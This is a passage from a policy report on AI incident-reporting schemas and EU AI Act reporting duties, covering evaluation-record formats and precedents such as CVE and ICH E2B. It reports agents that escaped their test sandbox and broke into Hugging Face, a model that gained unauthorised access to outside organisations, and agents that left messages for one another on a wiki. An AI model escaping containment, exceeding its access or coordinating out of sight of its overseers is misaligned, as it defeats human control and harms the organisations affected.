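The official forms are unsettled too. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented a draft on 26 September. Comments were open until 7 November, and no final version seems to have followed. The Commission wanted to align the draft with the OECD's framework and asked for examples of overlap with other reporting rules.

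OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* says the draft template has five sections, starting with administrative information and data on the system. It also describes a serious incident as one in which a system "causes or may cause" one of the listed harms. But the Act's definition requires the harm to have happened, so a form built from OlarteMoure's wording would collect near misses that Article 73 doesn't cover.

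The draft guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out. The Commission published a separate template for them on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9 of the code, according to Digital Policy Alert. A developer whose high-risk recruitment tool runs on its own general-purpose model may therefore have to send the AI Office two reports on the same event, each on a different template.

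The 2026 amendments also change who is informed of an incident. Under Article 73, a provider reports to the country where the incident happened. Under the new Article 75(1a), it reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. So if a recruitment tool from a company with its representative in Ireland harms applicants in Poland, the AI Office has to inform the Irish authority, but that clause doesn't oblige it to inform the Polish one. A country field in the shared record would at least show the Irish authority which country's authority to contact.

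Other laws can require additional reports. A&O Shearman notes that banks and other financial firms already report major computer incidents on standard templates under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, and that the AI Act adds a report only if the incident involves fundamental rights. A bank would report a day-long crash of its lending system under the Resilience Act and discriminatory loan refusals under the AI Act. If one faulty update caused both problems, the bank may have to file both reports. White & Case (2026) expects a proposed single entry point for EU incident reports to have limited impact, because some of the overlapping reporting duties would fall outside it. Regulators in several member states could also open separate proceedings on the same facts.

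ETSI lists four provisions based on a UK code of practice as obligations to share information. They cover an audit trail, plans for incidents and recovery, support for affected users, and logs. A British developer that followed them would have most of the facts for a good incident report but no designated recipient, because none of the four requires a report to an authority.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

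In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, a recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent the companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

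Article 73 almost certainly didn't require a report, so none of its 15-day, 10-day or two-day limits applied. The Act's high-risk rules were still on hold, and the article covers systems on the EU market. The Act extends the duty to tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but a test that was supposed to stay inside an isolated environment fits that description poorly.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty took effect two months too late to cover the event. If the event happened again, the manufacturer of any product whose weakness the agents exploited would have to send a warning within 24 hours. The developer of the agents would have different information about the incident, but the law wouldn't require it to report unless the incident affected one of its own products.

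Article 55 of the AI Act is the most plausible basis for a duty to report the break-in, but Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Breaking into a computer system isn't one of the four results in the definition of a serious incident, so whether a break-in is reportable depends on what followed. If the intruders obtained personal data, they might have caused an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which is one of the four. If someone stopped them before they did any damage, the event might not meet the definition. Any required report was due "without undue delay", which sets no fixed deadline.

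The same event would easily qualify under the definitions in the technical schemas. The OECD would class it as at least a hazard, and the ISO/IEC draft would count it as an incident even if no harm followed. But OpenAI's lawyers would still have to test the event against each law's wording.

OpenAI's handling of two other events shows how much depends on that judgement. In the first, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German collaborative website for developers, to store results, exchange links and leave hints for later agents. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. In the second, the RubyGems incident, the Commission knew about the event and was in contact with the company, but OpenAI filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI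 n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compares the DseWiki case with the legal definition and finds that it fits poorly. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account identified a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and a little-used wiki full of agents' messages falls well short of serious damage to property. He suggests that OpenAI may have filed because a narrow reading would have looked bad after it had promised to disclose more. The code also makes filing less risky, since it states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If Hennis is right, the official file contains an event that fell below the threshold, and it may lack others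 that were closer to it. The number of reports would then depend partly on how cautious each company's lawyers are, as well as on how often AI systems cause serious harm.

The code also gives developers a reason to keep records of events they don't have to report. Hennis points out that near misses appear three times in the code and nowhere in the Act. Signatories must reassess their safety frameworks if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Such events can also be grounds for updating their model reports, and signatories must consider them when looking for new risks. A schema that covered only reportable incidents would not support these uses.

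### Filling in the forms

The table shows how the break-in would fit the fields that the OECD and ETSI share. It uses the OECD's wording where the two lists describe a field differently.

| Field | Entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Link between system and event | direct cause | can't mark the link as suspected rather than established |
| Date of first occurrence | July 2026 | ETSI's format needs a day |
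| Country | uncertain | could mean the location of the agents, the servers or the people affected |
| System name and version | OpenAI agents | a model under test may have only an internal name |
| Severity | incident or serious hazard | depends on what harm followed |
| Harm type | economic/property | mandatory even if no harm followed |
| Affected parties | business | no space for how many |
| Business function | research and development | the closest option to "during a test" |
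| Breadth of deployment | pilot project | a test isn't really a deployment |
| Several AI systems | yes, with a short explanation | unclear whether copies of one model count as several systems |
| Autonomy | high (human out of the loop) | none |
| Actions taken | remediation | no option for measures the company only plans to take |
| Steps to reproduce | blank | a public answer could help attackers |

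The lack of a field for tests matters because readers should draw a different conclusion when an incident happens during a test. Here, the containment around a test failed, whereas the same break-in by a product with a million customers would point to a failure in ordinary use. The ISO/IEC committee could easily fix this by adding a field for the life-cycle stage. A note to its definition, which Garris reproduces, says that harm can happen at any point in an AI system's life cycle and refers to an existing ISO/IEC list of the stages, which could supply the field's permitted values.

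Incidents involving groups of agents are harder to describe. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four cybersecurity experts attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 DseWiki pages, made between 11 May and 2 July, to 3,103 agents. That is an average of fewer than five edits per agent. Most of these edits would probably have looked harmless on their own, and the event only became alarming when somebody noticed that the agents were leaving messages for one another. A form designed around a single faulty product has only a yes/no box and space for a short explanation to cover all of this. It would help to add fields for the number of agents, whether they ran on the same model, and whether they communicated.

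The forms also do not separate actual harm from possible harm. For the break-in, "economic/property" could record a real loss or a prevented one, and a severity field that allows several ticks may not show which. Separate fields for actual and possible harm would solve the problem, and the first could stay empty when no harm occurred.

Dates cause the most trouble for regulators. The legal deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, but the OECD and ETSI lists only include the date the event first occurred. The DseWiki activity began on 11 May, and the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received OpenAI's report. The Commission declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had reported promptly or months late. The date of awareness and the date of each report should have their own fields, because providers of general-purpose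 models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

The two lists also have no way to show that a report is incomplete. Article 73 lets a supplier send a short first report and a full one later, but these would become two records with nothing to connect them. Adding a report status ("first", "update" or "final") and a number that stays the same from the first report to the last would fix this.

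Finally, the forms record what has already been done, while Article 55 requires a developer to describe possible corrective measures. After the DseWiki report, the Commission's spokesperson stressed that companies have to be precise about the measures they intend to take. The OECD's field is for actions already taken. A regulator that relied on it would learn that a company had shut down the agents, but would have to search the free text for the company's plans to prevent a repetition.

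### One name for the model

An incident record is much more useful when an inspector can also find the evaluations of the same model. Suppose the supplier of the rota software, Shiftwright 4.2, builds its next version on Heron-2, the chatbot model from the first section whose abusive replies a laboratory counted. Shiftwright 5.0 then sends an employee several abusive messages about her absences. The incident record lists Shiftwright 5.0, and the evaluation lists Heron-2. A search for either name finds only one of the two records, so the inspector never learns that the laboratory had already measured the problem.

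The reverse search matters just as much to evaluators. If a model passes a test for abusive replies and then sends abusive replies to employees at three companies, the test probably missed something, but nobody can check unless the three incident records and the evaluation identify the same model. The code of practice also depends on this connection, because a developer can't update its report on a model after an incident without knowing which model was involved.

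The simplest part of the solution is to agree on one spelling for each model or product name. Variant spellings already split some models' results in the Every Eval Ever repository. An incident form with a free-text product field would produce many more, because injured employees and journalists would fill it in as well as engineers. A program could merge the variants using a list of accepted names and their known alternatives.

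The names also have to distinguish a product from the model inside it and from the software that lets the model use tools, because each can change separately. Both kinds of record therefore need the same separate fields for the product and its version, the developer, the model and its exact version, and the surrounding software. An employee who reports abusive messages can fill in the product and enter "unknown" for the rest, and the supplier or an investigator can complete the record later.

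Developers are best placed to issue the model identifiers, because they know when they replace one version with another. Models under test need identifiers too, so that an incident involving a model tested under a code name stays attached to that model when it is released under another name. The DseWiki researchers had to rely on agents' own claims to be OpenAI systems, which are weak evidence of who developed them and don't show which version was running.

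### What a crosswalk can and can't do

A crosswalk is a table that matches the fields and values of one schema to those of another. Some matches are exact, such as the title of an incident in the OECD and ETSI lists. Others lose information. When a program converts an OECD record with the severity "disaster" into ETSI's code, the severity becomes "serious incident", the highest level available. Converting the record back can't recover the original severity. A good crosswalk therefore labels each match as exact, broader, narrower or missing, and the software keeps the original record.

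The next table tries to map the shared fields onto the questions a provider has to answer under Article 73.

| Legal question | Nearest field | Can software answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did anybody die? | quantity of harm, "death" | yes, if the reporter completed this optional field |
| Was the harm to health serious? | quantity of harm, "injury" | no, because a sprain and a coma get the same entry |
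| Was the disruption of infrastructure serious and irreversible? | critical infrastructure | no, because nothing records how long it lasted or whether it ended |
| Did it infringe an EU-law obligation that protects fundamental rights? | effect on rights | no, because a lawyer has to judge |
| Was the harm to property serious? | quantity of harm, "economic losses" | no, because the form has no amount |
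| Is the system high-risk? | industry and business function | only as a first guess |
| When did the provider become aware? | none | no |

Only one of the seven questions gets a reliable answer, and only when somebody has filled in an optional field. The questions about injury, infrastructure, property and awareness fail largely because the record lacks a fact that somebody knew at the time, so better fields would help with all four. Extra fields won't answer the question about fundamental rights, because a lawyer has to apply a legal standard to the facts. They also won't resolve differences between laws. If one country counts near misses and another doesn't, an accurate crosswalk will show the difference but won't remove it.

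Crosswalks also need maintenance. Matching six schemas directly to one another takes 15 tables (6 × 5 ÷ 2), while matching each schema to a shared core takes six. With a shared core, when one schema gets a new version, its users have to revise one table rather than five. However, translating through the core loses any detail that two schemas share but the core lacks.

### Extensions, shared numbers and translation

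A core-and-extension design reduces that loss. Every record has the same small set of core fields, and each jurisdiction or sector adds its own labelled extension. For the bank whose update crashed its lending system and caused discrimination, the core would hold the date, the country, the system and what happened. One extension would cover the technical failure for the financial regulator, and another would cover the discrimination for the AI Act. Software that doesn't recognise an extension can leave it untouched and still read the core.

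The design doesn't prevent duplication by itself. The financial regulator's extension might have a field named "time of detection" and the AI Act extension one named "date of awareness", so the bank would enter the same fact twice. Someone has to notice when several extensions contain the same field and move it into the core. An extension also must not redefine a core field. If the AI Act extension changed "incident" to mean "serious incident", a foreign database that ignored the extension would misread the record.

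Putting a shared incident number in every message would also let the Commission see when several of them concern one event. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident has to inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider also reports the incident, and the national authority notifies the Commission. If the case concerns fundamental rights, the national authority also informs the bodies that protect them. One collapse in a warehouse could therefore generate half a dozen messages.

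Part 1 of ETSI's specification defines an identifier as a string of letters and numbers that "uniquely identifies an AI Incident", but neither the directory nor the incident report has a field for one. The field would be easy to add. Each authority could issue identifiers with its own prefix, so no global register would be needed, and a record could list the identifiers that other authorities had given to the same incident.

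An incident number can link two reports only after somebody has recognised that they describe the same event. The victim of a break-in may report an unknown intruder weeks before the developer realises that its own agents were responsible. The scheme would have to let authorities link two numbers afterwards, and split one number if an investigation found two separate events. A long series of events would need one number for the whole series and others for its parts. Otherwise, one database might count DseWiki as one incident and another as thousands.

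Software can convert file formats and translate languages. It is most reliable with fixed values, because a schema can store a code for "psychological harm" and display it in Polish, Irish or Japanese. Free text is riskier. A program can translate a German inspector's account of a near miss into good English, but a foreign regulator can't learn from the translation whether a near miss is reportable there. A language model could also fill in missing fields from the description. It might infer "workers" from "night-shift picker", but it might also infer a cause that nobody has established. Any value a program has guessed should be labelled as a guess, with the original text beside it.

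All these techniques assume that the recipient is allowed to see the record, which is sometimes the harder problem. Under the 2026 amendments, information that the AI Office collects through its new supervisory powers can be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. That seems to rule out giving a file to a Californian regulator to enforce Californian law, however well the fields match. The amendments help more within Europe, where national bodies that protect fundamental rights can now request documentation in "machine-readable format" from the authorities that supervise AI systems. The amendments don't specify which format, so a Spanish equality body could receive files with different structures from two offices and be unable to compare them.

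### One global schema or many mappings

The first argument for a single global schema is time pressure. A company with 24 hours to file one report and two days to file another doesn't have time to interpret several forms while its engineers are still trying to stop the incident. Copies of a schema also diverge, as ETSI's version of the OECD list did within about a year. Every difference then needs a rule in the crosswalk between them, and some of those rules will be wrong.

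People who think mapping is enough can point to the EU. Despite having one legislature and one Commission, it has two templates for serious AI incidents, a separate system for digital products and another for finance. Some of this variety is justified, since a financial regulator and an equality body need different facts. Lawmakers have also become warier of compulsory forms. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a harmonised template for plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and substituted guidance and a voluntary template to give providers more flexibility. If the EU won't impose a single form on its own companies for these plans, a worldwide form that covers every legal question looks unrealistic.

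Supporters of mapping tend to overlook, however, that it can only move facts from one record to another if someone wrote them down. If the first report doesn't say when the company became aware of the incident, no crosswalk will recover the date for the regulator who needs it.

A single schema is worth having for the basic facts, and mapping between schemas is good enough for most of the rest. The global core should record what happened in terms that don't depend on any one law: how many people were hurt and what treatment they needed, how long a service was down and whether it recovered, how much money was lost, whether the system was under test, and when the company found out. Legal labels such as "serious incident" belong in the extensions, along with the name of the law that defines them.

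Under this approach, companies would report more than some laws require, and their lawyers may resist writing down facts that another regulator could use against them. Many companies wouldn't volunteer the extra detail until other jurisdictions adopted the code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But recording the detail is much less work than investigating the same event again. If the warehouse record includes the facts that one employee spent a night in hospital and that the supplier learned of it on 1 March, regulators in two countries can reach different conclusions about whether the harm was serious without going back to the supplier.

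## Getting a published schema used: legal references, software and precedents

Companies and testers mostly adopt a published schema because a law rewards them for using it, because regulators ask for its fields on their forms, or because their software already produces records in that format. All three helped spread the record formats for software flaws, drug side effects and faulty medical devices. In each of those fields, the first widely used version came from outside the formal standards bodies.

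### What a citation in the Official Journal does

EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for AI, is the first to carry the AI Act's presumption of conformity. The Commission cited it in October 2026, 41 months after requesting it. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, providers of high-risk systems who follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17, which requires them to have a quality management system.

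Suppose an inspector visits the supplier of the warehouse rota software in 2028. The supplier has to convince her that its management system satisfies Article 17, unless the system follows EN 18286, in which case she has to show that it falls short. The standard is voluntary, but ignoring it means more work and more legal risk. The European Commission wrote in a reply to the European Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". That overstates the effect, because an authority can disprove the presumption of compliance.

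Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, also limits the presumption to the requirements that a standard covers. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation. Article 17 includes a procedure for reporting serious incidents, so the rota supplier should have someone responsible for reporting the employee's collapse. But a management standard isn't a data format, so two suppliers with equally good procedures could still submit reports with different fields.

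None of the ten subjects in the Commission's request is a format for incident reports or evaluation results. The closest are logging, accuracy, robustness, and quality management, which includes monitoring after sale. ISO/IEC 25870, the incident standard, could still gain some legal effect indirectly. European standards can refer to international ones, so a later edition of EN 18286 could require providers to record incidents using the ISO/IEC fields. If the Commission cited that edition, providers would have a legal reason to use those fields.

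The international text would have to fit the Act first. The European Commission says ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, can't replace EN 18286 because its goals and definitions don't match the Act's. The ISO/IEC incident draft could face the same objection because it counts near misses and Article 73 doesn't. A severity field that clearly separates near misses from harm would make the objection much easier to answer.

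### The missing request for general-purpose models

Article 40 of the Act also extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that meet harmonised standards. It requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", including, "as applicable", standards for the duties of the models' developers. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools. But according to the European Parliament, the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the code of practice first.

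The code gives developers a practical way to show that they comply, but following it creates no legal presumption that they do. Recital 117 of the Act, which the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, also lets them rely on "alternative adequate means" instead. One developer could therefore document its evaluations in Every Eval Ever records, another in Inspect logs and a third in a PDF, and the AI Office would have to interpret all three formats.

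The Commission could in principle write the rules itself, as "common specifications". The text in the European Commission's *Article 41* gives these the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, although the Commission's own FAQ and the Parliament's briefing both describe that presumption as unique to harmonised standards. In the Act as adopted in 2024, however, the Commission can use this power only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate.

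If the Commission requested a standard in October 2026 and the process took as long as it did for EN 18286, the Commission would cite the standard in about March 2030. A list of agent settings chosen now would probably be out of date by then, which is a reason to wait before standardising them. That reason doesn't apply to core fields such as the model, the benchmark and the unit of the score, so the Commission could make a narrow request for those without waiting to see how the code of practice works.

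Article 40 of the Act requires any request the Commission makes to include work on reporting and documentation to improve the resource performance of AI systems, such as their energy consumption, and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. It has no equivalent requirement for the format of evaluation results, so someone would have to argue for including that format in a request.

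### A regulator's form can settle the fields first

A regulator can set a schema by publishing a form and expecting companies to fill it in. Companies then design their internal records around the questions on the form, and software suppliers sell products that produce the answers. The European Commission's two templates for serious AI incidents could have this effect before ISO/IEC publishes its standard, planned for October 2027.

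Suppose the rota supplier builds its incident log in early 2027 around the Commission's template. If the ISO/IEC standard then arrives with different names and permitted values, adopting it would mean paying for a conversion that no authority requires, so the supplier will probably keep the log as it is. Companies risk a fine for missing a required report but no penalty for ignoring the OECD list, so they will use the official form wherever the two conflict.

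That is a problem if the form is poor. An authority writes its form to answer its own legal questions, and may not consider whether the answers will fit a foreign database or let researchers compare sectors. It may also publish the form as a document with boxes to fill in, without a machine-readable file. Two software suppliers could then store the same answer in different ways, though both would produce a printed page that satisfies the regulator.

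The form could still work with the international list, and the Commission has said that it wants to align its draft with the OECD's framework. If the final template used the same names and values for the basic facts and put the questions specific to the Act in a separate part, every company that filed a report in Europe would also produce an OECD-compatible record. The template for high-risk systems was still a draft when last checked, so the Commission can make this change before companies build anything around it.

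### Hugging Face and the three-field score

Many people use a file format without choosing it, because their software saves files in it. Every Eval Ever's best chance of spreading this way is its link to Hugging Face, where people compare and download models. In February 2026, the month Every Eval Ever launched, Hugging Face introduced Community Evals, a system for showing benchmark scores on its model pages.

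According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a benchmark's page on Hugging Face contains a file that describes how to run the test, in the format of the Inspect software. A model's page contains small files with its scores, which Hugging Face gathers into a leaderboard for each benchmark. Anyone can propose a score for any model. A badge shows whether the model's author submitted the score, another user did, or somebody verified it independently.

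A score file needs only the benchmark's dataset, the task and the value, though it can also link to a source. EvalEval's converter creates the file from an Every Eval Ever record and links back to that record. Somebody comparing models can then click a score to see the harness version and settings, if the tester recorded them.

This division of work is sensible, but it makes the short format the default on Hugging Face. A tester who only wants a place on the leaderboard can enter three facts and stop. Every Eval Ever benefits when testers also submit the full record, which the software encourages but doesn't require. If Hugging Face made the source link mandatory, many more testers would have a reason to write full records, though some would no doubt stop submitting scores.

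The converter is also limited for now to four of the about 2,200 benchmarks in the Every Eval Ever repository: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K. These four are well known, so they matter more than the average benchmark, but none tests agents. The model must also have a Hugging Face page for its scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the most tested models in the repository, are available only through hosted services and have no such page.

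Before proposing a score, the converter compares it with any result already on the model's page for the same benchmark and task, and labels a different number as a "score conflict". This catches typing errors, but it also flags accurate scores that differ because they came from different harnesses. Such a check would flag the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, even though both were right. The reviewer can open the full records to find out why the numbers differ, and the software asks for the reviewer's approval before it submits anything.

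The link can also carry over errors. The converter copies the evaluation time from Every Eval Ever into the date on Hugging Face, but for some HELM results that time is actually the time of conversion, so an old test could appear on a model's page as a recent one.

Readers could also misunderstand what the badges mean. An organisation that submits data through its own Hugging Face account gets a "verified" checkmark from EvalEval. The checkmark confirms who sent the numbers, so a developer can get one for a flattering score that no outsider has reproduced. Hugging Face separately labels scores as "independently verified", which is a much stronger claim. Model authors can close other people's proposals and hide results on their own pages, so the absence of a bad score is weak evidence of a model's quality.

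### Drupal's adoption, so far mostly a plan

Several groups of volunteers are adding AI features to Drupal, the web publishing project. Four of their projects had begun developing ways to test these features, and according to Drupal's proposal for a common approach, they might duplicate one another's work in incompatible formats. The proposal divides testing into five layers, from writing test cases at the bottom to packages for particular uses at the top. The second layer uses Every Eval Ever as its format for results.

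Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking* lists the work needed to adopt a shared schema. A contributor has converted test results into version 0.2.2 of the schema and published them as a demonstration. Each Drupal module still needs an adapter, a small program that translates its results into the shared format. The developers of the `ai_eval` module opened a task for its adapter on 20 May 2026, while the task for `ai_agents_test` was waiting for a discussion with that module's maintainer. The work counts as finished only when all the adapters are in the released code, so Drupal has chosen the schema but hasn't yet put it into general use.

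The choice is still informative because nobody required it. The proposal considered other ways of recording what an AI system does, including OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for tracking how software behaves as it runs, but found that none was clearly best. It selected Every Eval Ever as an output format. A module's maintainers can keep their own testing software and internal records, and adopt the shared format when they are ready. The decision therefore requires little immediate change, which probably explains why the volunteers could agree on it.

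Drupal's experience also shows how to extend a schema. The developers first planned to put their own information in a new top-level field called `x_drupal`. The schema doesn't permit unknown fields at that level, so a validator would have rejected every record. They put the information in `additional_details` instead, which the schema provides for extra facts. Other users' software can still read the score, the model and the other common fields.

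The schema doesn't fix what goes into the slot, so projects can record the same fact under different names. Drupal might store the version of a marking guide as "rubric version" while another project calls it "grading guide", and a search would treat them as unrelated. If several projects keep adding the same fact, the coalition should give it its own field.

### What the uptake figures count

The roughly 229,000 results in the Every Eval Ever repository mostly show how much the project has gathered and converted. The repository may include scores from a paper by someone who has never heard of the project.

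Better evidence of use would be the number of organisations that submit their own records, how many keep doing so for a year, and how many testing programs produce the format without a converter. The coalition could publish the first two from its submission history. High numbers would also strengthen a later application to a formal standards body by showing that people outside the project rely on the schema.

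Incident schemas need a similar measure. The number of reports that arrive with the fields filled in matters more than the number of databases that announce support for the OECD list, because a database can display all 29 fields and still receive only titles and descriptions.

### Three record formats that people did adopt

The next table compares three cases from other industries that have been through this process. The time to wide use runs from the first version to the first major official endorsement or requirement, so it is only a rough guide.

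| Schema | Who led | First version | Time to wide use | Role of a formal body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE, numbers for software flaws | MITRE, a US non-profit organisation | 1999 | 3 years, to a NIST recommendation for US agencies | the ITU adopted it in 2011 |
| ICH E2B, reports of drug side effects | regulators and drug companies | 1997 | 8 years, to a requirement in the EU | ISO published a revised version in 2011 |
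| IMDRF codes, medical-device incidents | regulators | 2017 | 3 years, to the EU's incident form | ISO had published its own codes in 2005 |

### CVE: one number for each software flaw

In the 1990s, every maker of security scanners had its own names for the flaws its product could find, so a company that ran two scanners couldn't easily tell whether they had found the same flaw. In 1999 MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, published Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a list of 321 flaws, each with a number, a short description and references.

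The CVE list was useful because it contained so little. MITRE left severity scoring to other systems. A scanner maker could add the CVE number to its existing records without changing anything else, and the number then linked those records to everyone else's. In 2002 NIST recommended that US agencies give preference to security products that used the numbers, which gave suppliers a commercial reason to adopt them. Security teams were already using CVE every day when the ITU made it an international Recommendation in 2011.

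CVE's first problems came as it grew, because the original format had room for only 9,999 numbers a year. MITRE lengthened the format in 2014, and toolmakers had to update any software that expected four digits. CVE descriptions also depended on other organisations. NIST adds severity scores and product names to CVE entries in its own database, and when it slowed this work in early 2024, thousands of entries piled up without them.

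The most serious problem was funding, because MITRE ran the CVE system under a contract with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. In a letter to the CVE board that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it at the last moment, by 11 months according to reports at the time. Companies around the world depended on a list that one government could stop funding, and most had never had to consider that risk.

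Some board members responded by announcing an independent foundation to take over the programme. In Luxembourg, the computer incident response centre CIRCL launched GCVE, the decentralised system whose directory design ETSI later borrowed. Each GCVE numbering authority puts its own number in front of the identifiers it issues, and it doesn't have to ask a central office for a block of numbers or wait for approval of each entry. Existing CVE numbers remain valid under the prefix 0.

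Decentralisation brings back some of the original difficulty, because two authorities may give the same flaw different numbers and somebody then has to notice and link them. GCVE also still needs a common list of its authorities, though anyone can keep a copy. GCVE is too new to show how well decentralisation works at the scale of CVE, which most security tools still use by default.

The CVE case is a good argument for giving each AI incident a shared number, but it also suggests that relying on a single funder for the register is risky. Giving each authority its own prefix would solve the funding problem. Deciding whether two reports describe the same incident would still be harder than it is for software, where two researchers who find a flaw can compare the faulty lines of code. Two reports of a chatbot encouraging self-harm might concern one victim or two, and the people who could tell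 may not be allowed to share the victim's name.

Evaluation records have a similar weak point. Hugging Face hosts the Every Eval Ever repository, the model pages and the leaderboards, so a change in its policy could affect all of them. A regularly updated copy at a university or public archive would cost little, and the coalition would do well to arrange one before it is needed.

### ICH E2B: reporting side effects across borders

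Drug companies had a version of the AI developer's problem decades earlier. If a patient in Japan had a bad reaction to a drug also sold in Europe and the United States, the company owed reports to several regulators. An international medical council, CIOMS, published a common paper form for these reports in 1990. In 1997, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies work together, turned them into a list of data elements called E2B.

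E2B has several fields that the AI incident lists lack. Each report has a worldwide case number that stays the same when one organisation passes the report to another. It also records when the sender received the first and latest information, and it can link to related reports or cancel an earlier one. A company can therefore send a short report about a patient in hospital, update it when the patient recovers, and withdraw it if the patient turns out to have taken a different drug. The ISO/IEC committee could copy these fields almost unchanged.

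The vocabulary changes separately from the form. Reporters choose the name of the reaction from MedDRA, a medical dictionary updated twice a year, so regulators don't need to revise E2B when doctors recognise a new condition. Lists of AI tasks and types of harm could work the same way.

Law then made the format routine. The EU required electronic reports from November 2005, eight years after the first version of E2B. The United States didn't require them until 2015, though many companies had started voluntarily long before. Companies that had to send thousands of reports also had reason to prefer one format, because they could buy one system and use it in every major market.

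Regulators were slow to require the next revision. ICH circulated a draft in 2005, then decided to develop the technical part with formal standards bodies so that hospitals and other health organisations could use it too. ISO and HL7, which writes standards for health data, published the result in 2011. The EU did not require it until June 2022, more than ten years after publication, and the United States set April 2026 as its deadline.

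The change was difficult partly because the two versions organise some facts differently. Suppose a patient develops a rash and liver failure. The older version marks the whole case as life-threatening, while the newer one records how serious each reaction was. A program converting the old report can't determine from that mark that only the liver failure was life-threatening. It can copy "life-threatening" to both reactions, but that makes the rash look far worse than it was. Regulators and companies needed conversion tools, new software and long periods in which both versions were valid.

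ISO was only partly to blame for the delay. The new version was more detailed, regulators had to rebuild large databases, and companies already had systems that worked. This case suggests that the first widely used version of a schema may last for 20 years, including its mistakes. An AI incident schema should therefore record severity separately for each harm from the start, because a later version can't recover that detail from old records.

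The AI industry has nothing quite like ICH. Regulators in ICH's three founding markets could refuse to approve a drug or take it off sale, and drug companies were already used to reporting to them. AI developers face a fairly new reporting duty in Europe and a mix of rules elsewhere. The E2B approach is easiest to transfer to reports from large developers, which have staff and records, and is less useful to an injured employee who only ever files one report.

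### IMDRF codes: when regulators replaced a formal list

Medical-device incident codes are the exception to the usual order, because a formal body published first. ISO issued a technical specification with adverse-event codes in 2005 and revised it in 2011. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had its own, longer list, so a manufacturer could code the same broken pump differently depending on where it reported the incident.

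The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which device regulators founded in 2011, drew on these lists to write a common one. It published the codes for device problems in 2017 and added others over the next few years. The European form for manufacturers' incident reports has used the IMDRF codes since January 2020. ISO's codes had the formal status, but manufacturers used the regulators' codes because the regulators controlled the reporting forms.

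The system separates facts that the AI lists tend to merge. If an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug, one code describes what the device did, another the patient's symptoms, another the consequence, such as a longer stay in hospital, and others what the investigation found. There is also a code for no effect on health. Adding a similar option to the AI forms would solve the problem of reporting OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, since the forms require a type of harm even if no harm followed.

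Harmonisation was still incomplete, because the FDA kept its own code numbers and publishes a table matching them to IMDRF's. IMDRF updates the codes every year, so manufacturers have to update their software and be careful when they compare older reports with newer ones. This extra work is manageable, and the annual updates are much faster than the revision of E2B.

The lesson about forms applies directly to AI. If the authorities that receive AI incident reports agreed on a list, companies would use it whether or not ISO/IEC had approved it. The codes are less well suited to AI. Investigators can use them to record that a scanner had a software problem, but the cause of an AI failure may lie in the training data, the model, the instructions or the way a hospital used the system. Investigators know much less about distinguishing these causes than engineers know about diagnosing broken pumps.

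### The difference in order for AI

CVE and the original E2B had users before they had formal recognition. ISO/IEC 25870, by contrast, starts from the OECD list, a careful synthesis of existing databases that no regulator is known to have used to collect many reports. ISO/IEC would therefore be approving a design before anyone has learned which questions reporters misunderstand. Manufacturers can leave even a formal list unused if the authorities prefer their own codes, as the device codes of 2005 show.

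Every Eval Ever is closer to the early CVE, with a small team, a public list and tools that let people join without replacing what they have. It has no equivalent of NIST's 2002 recommendation of CVE. If a government institute asked for evaluation results in the format, or even said it would accept them, laboratories would have a stronger reason to produce complete records than a badge on a model page gives them. The institute could do this without waiting for a formal standard.

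These precedents are all successes. Many other informal formats presumably attracted a few enthusiasts and then disappeared without being documented, so the precedents don't show that a format started outside a formal body is likely to succeed. They are more useful for showing that once people depended on a format, even obvious improvements became slow and difficult.

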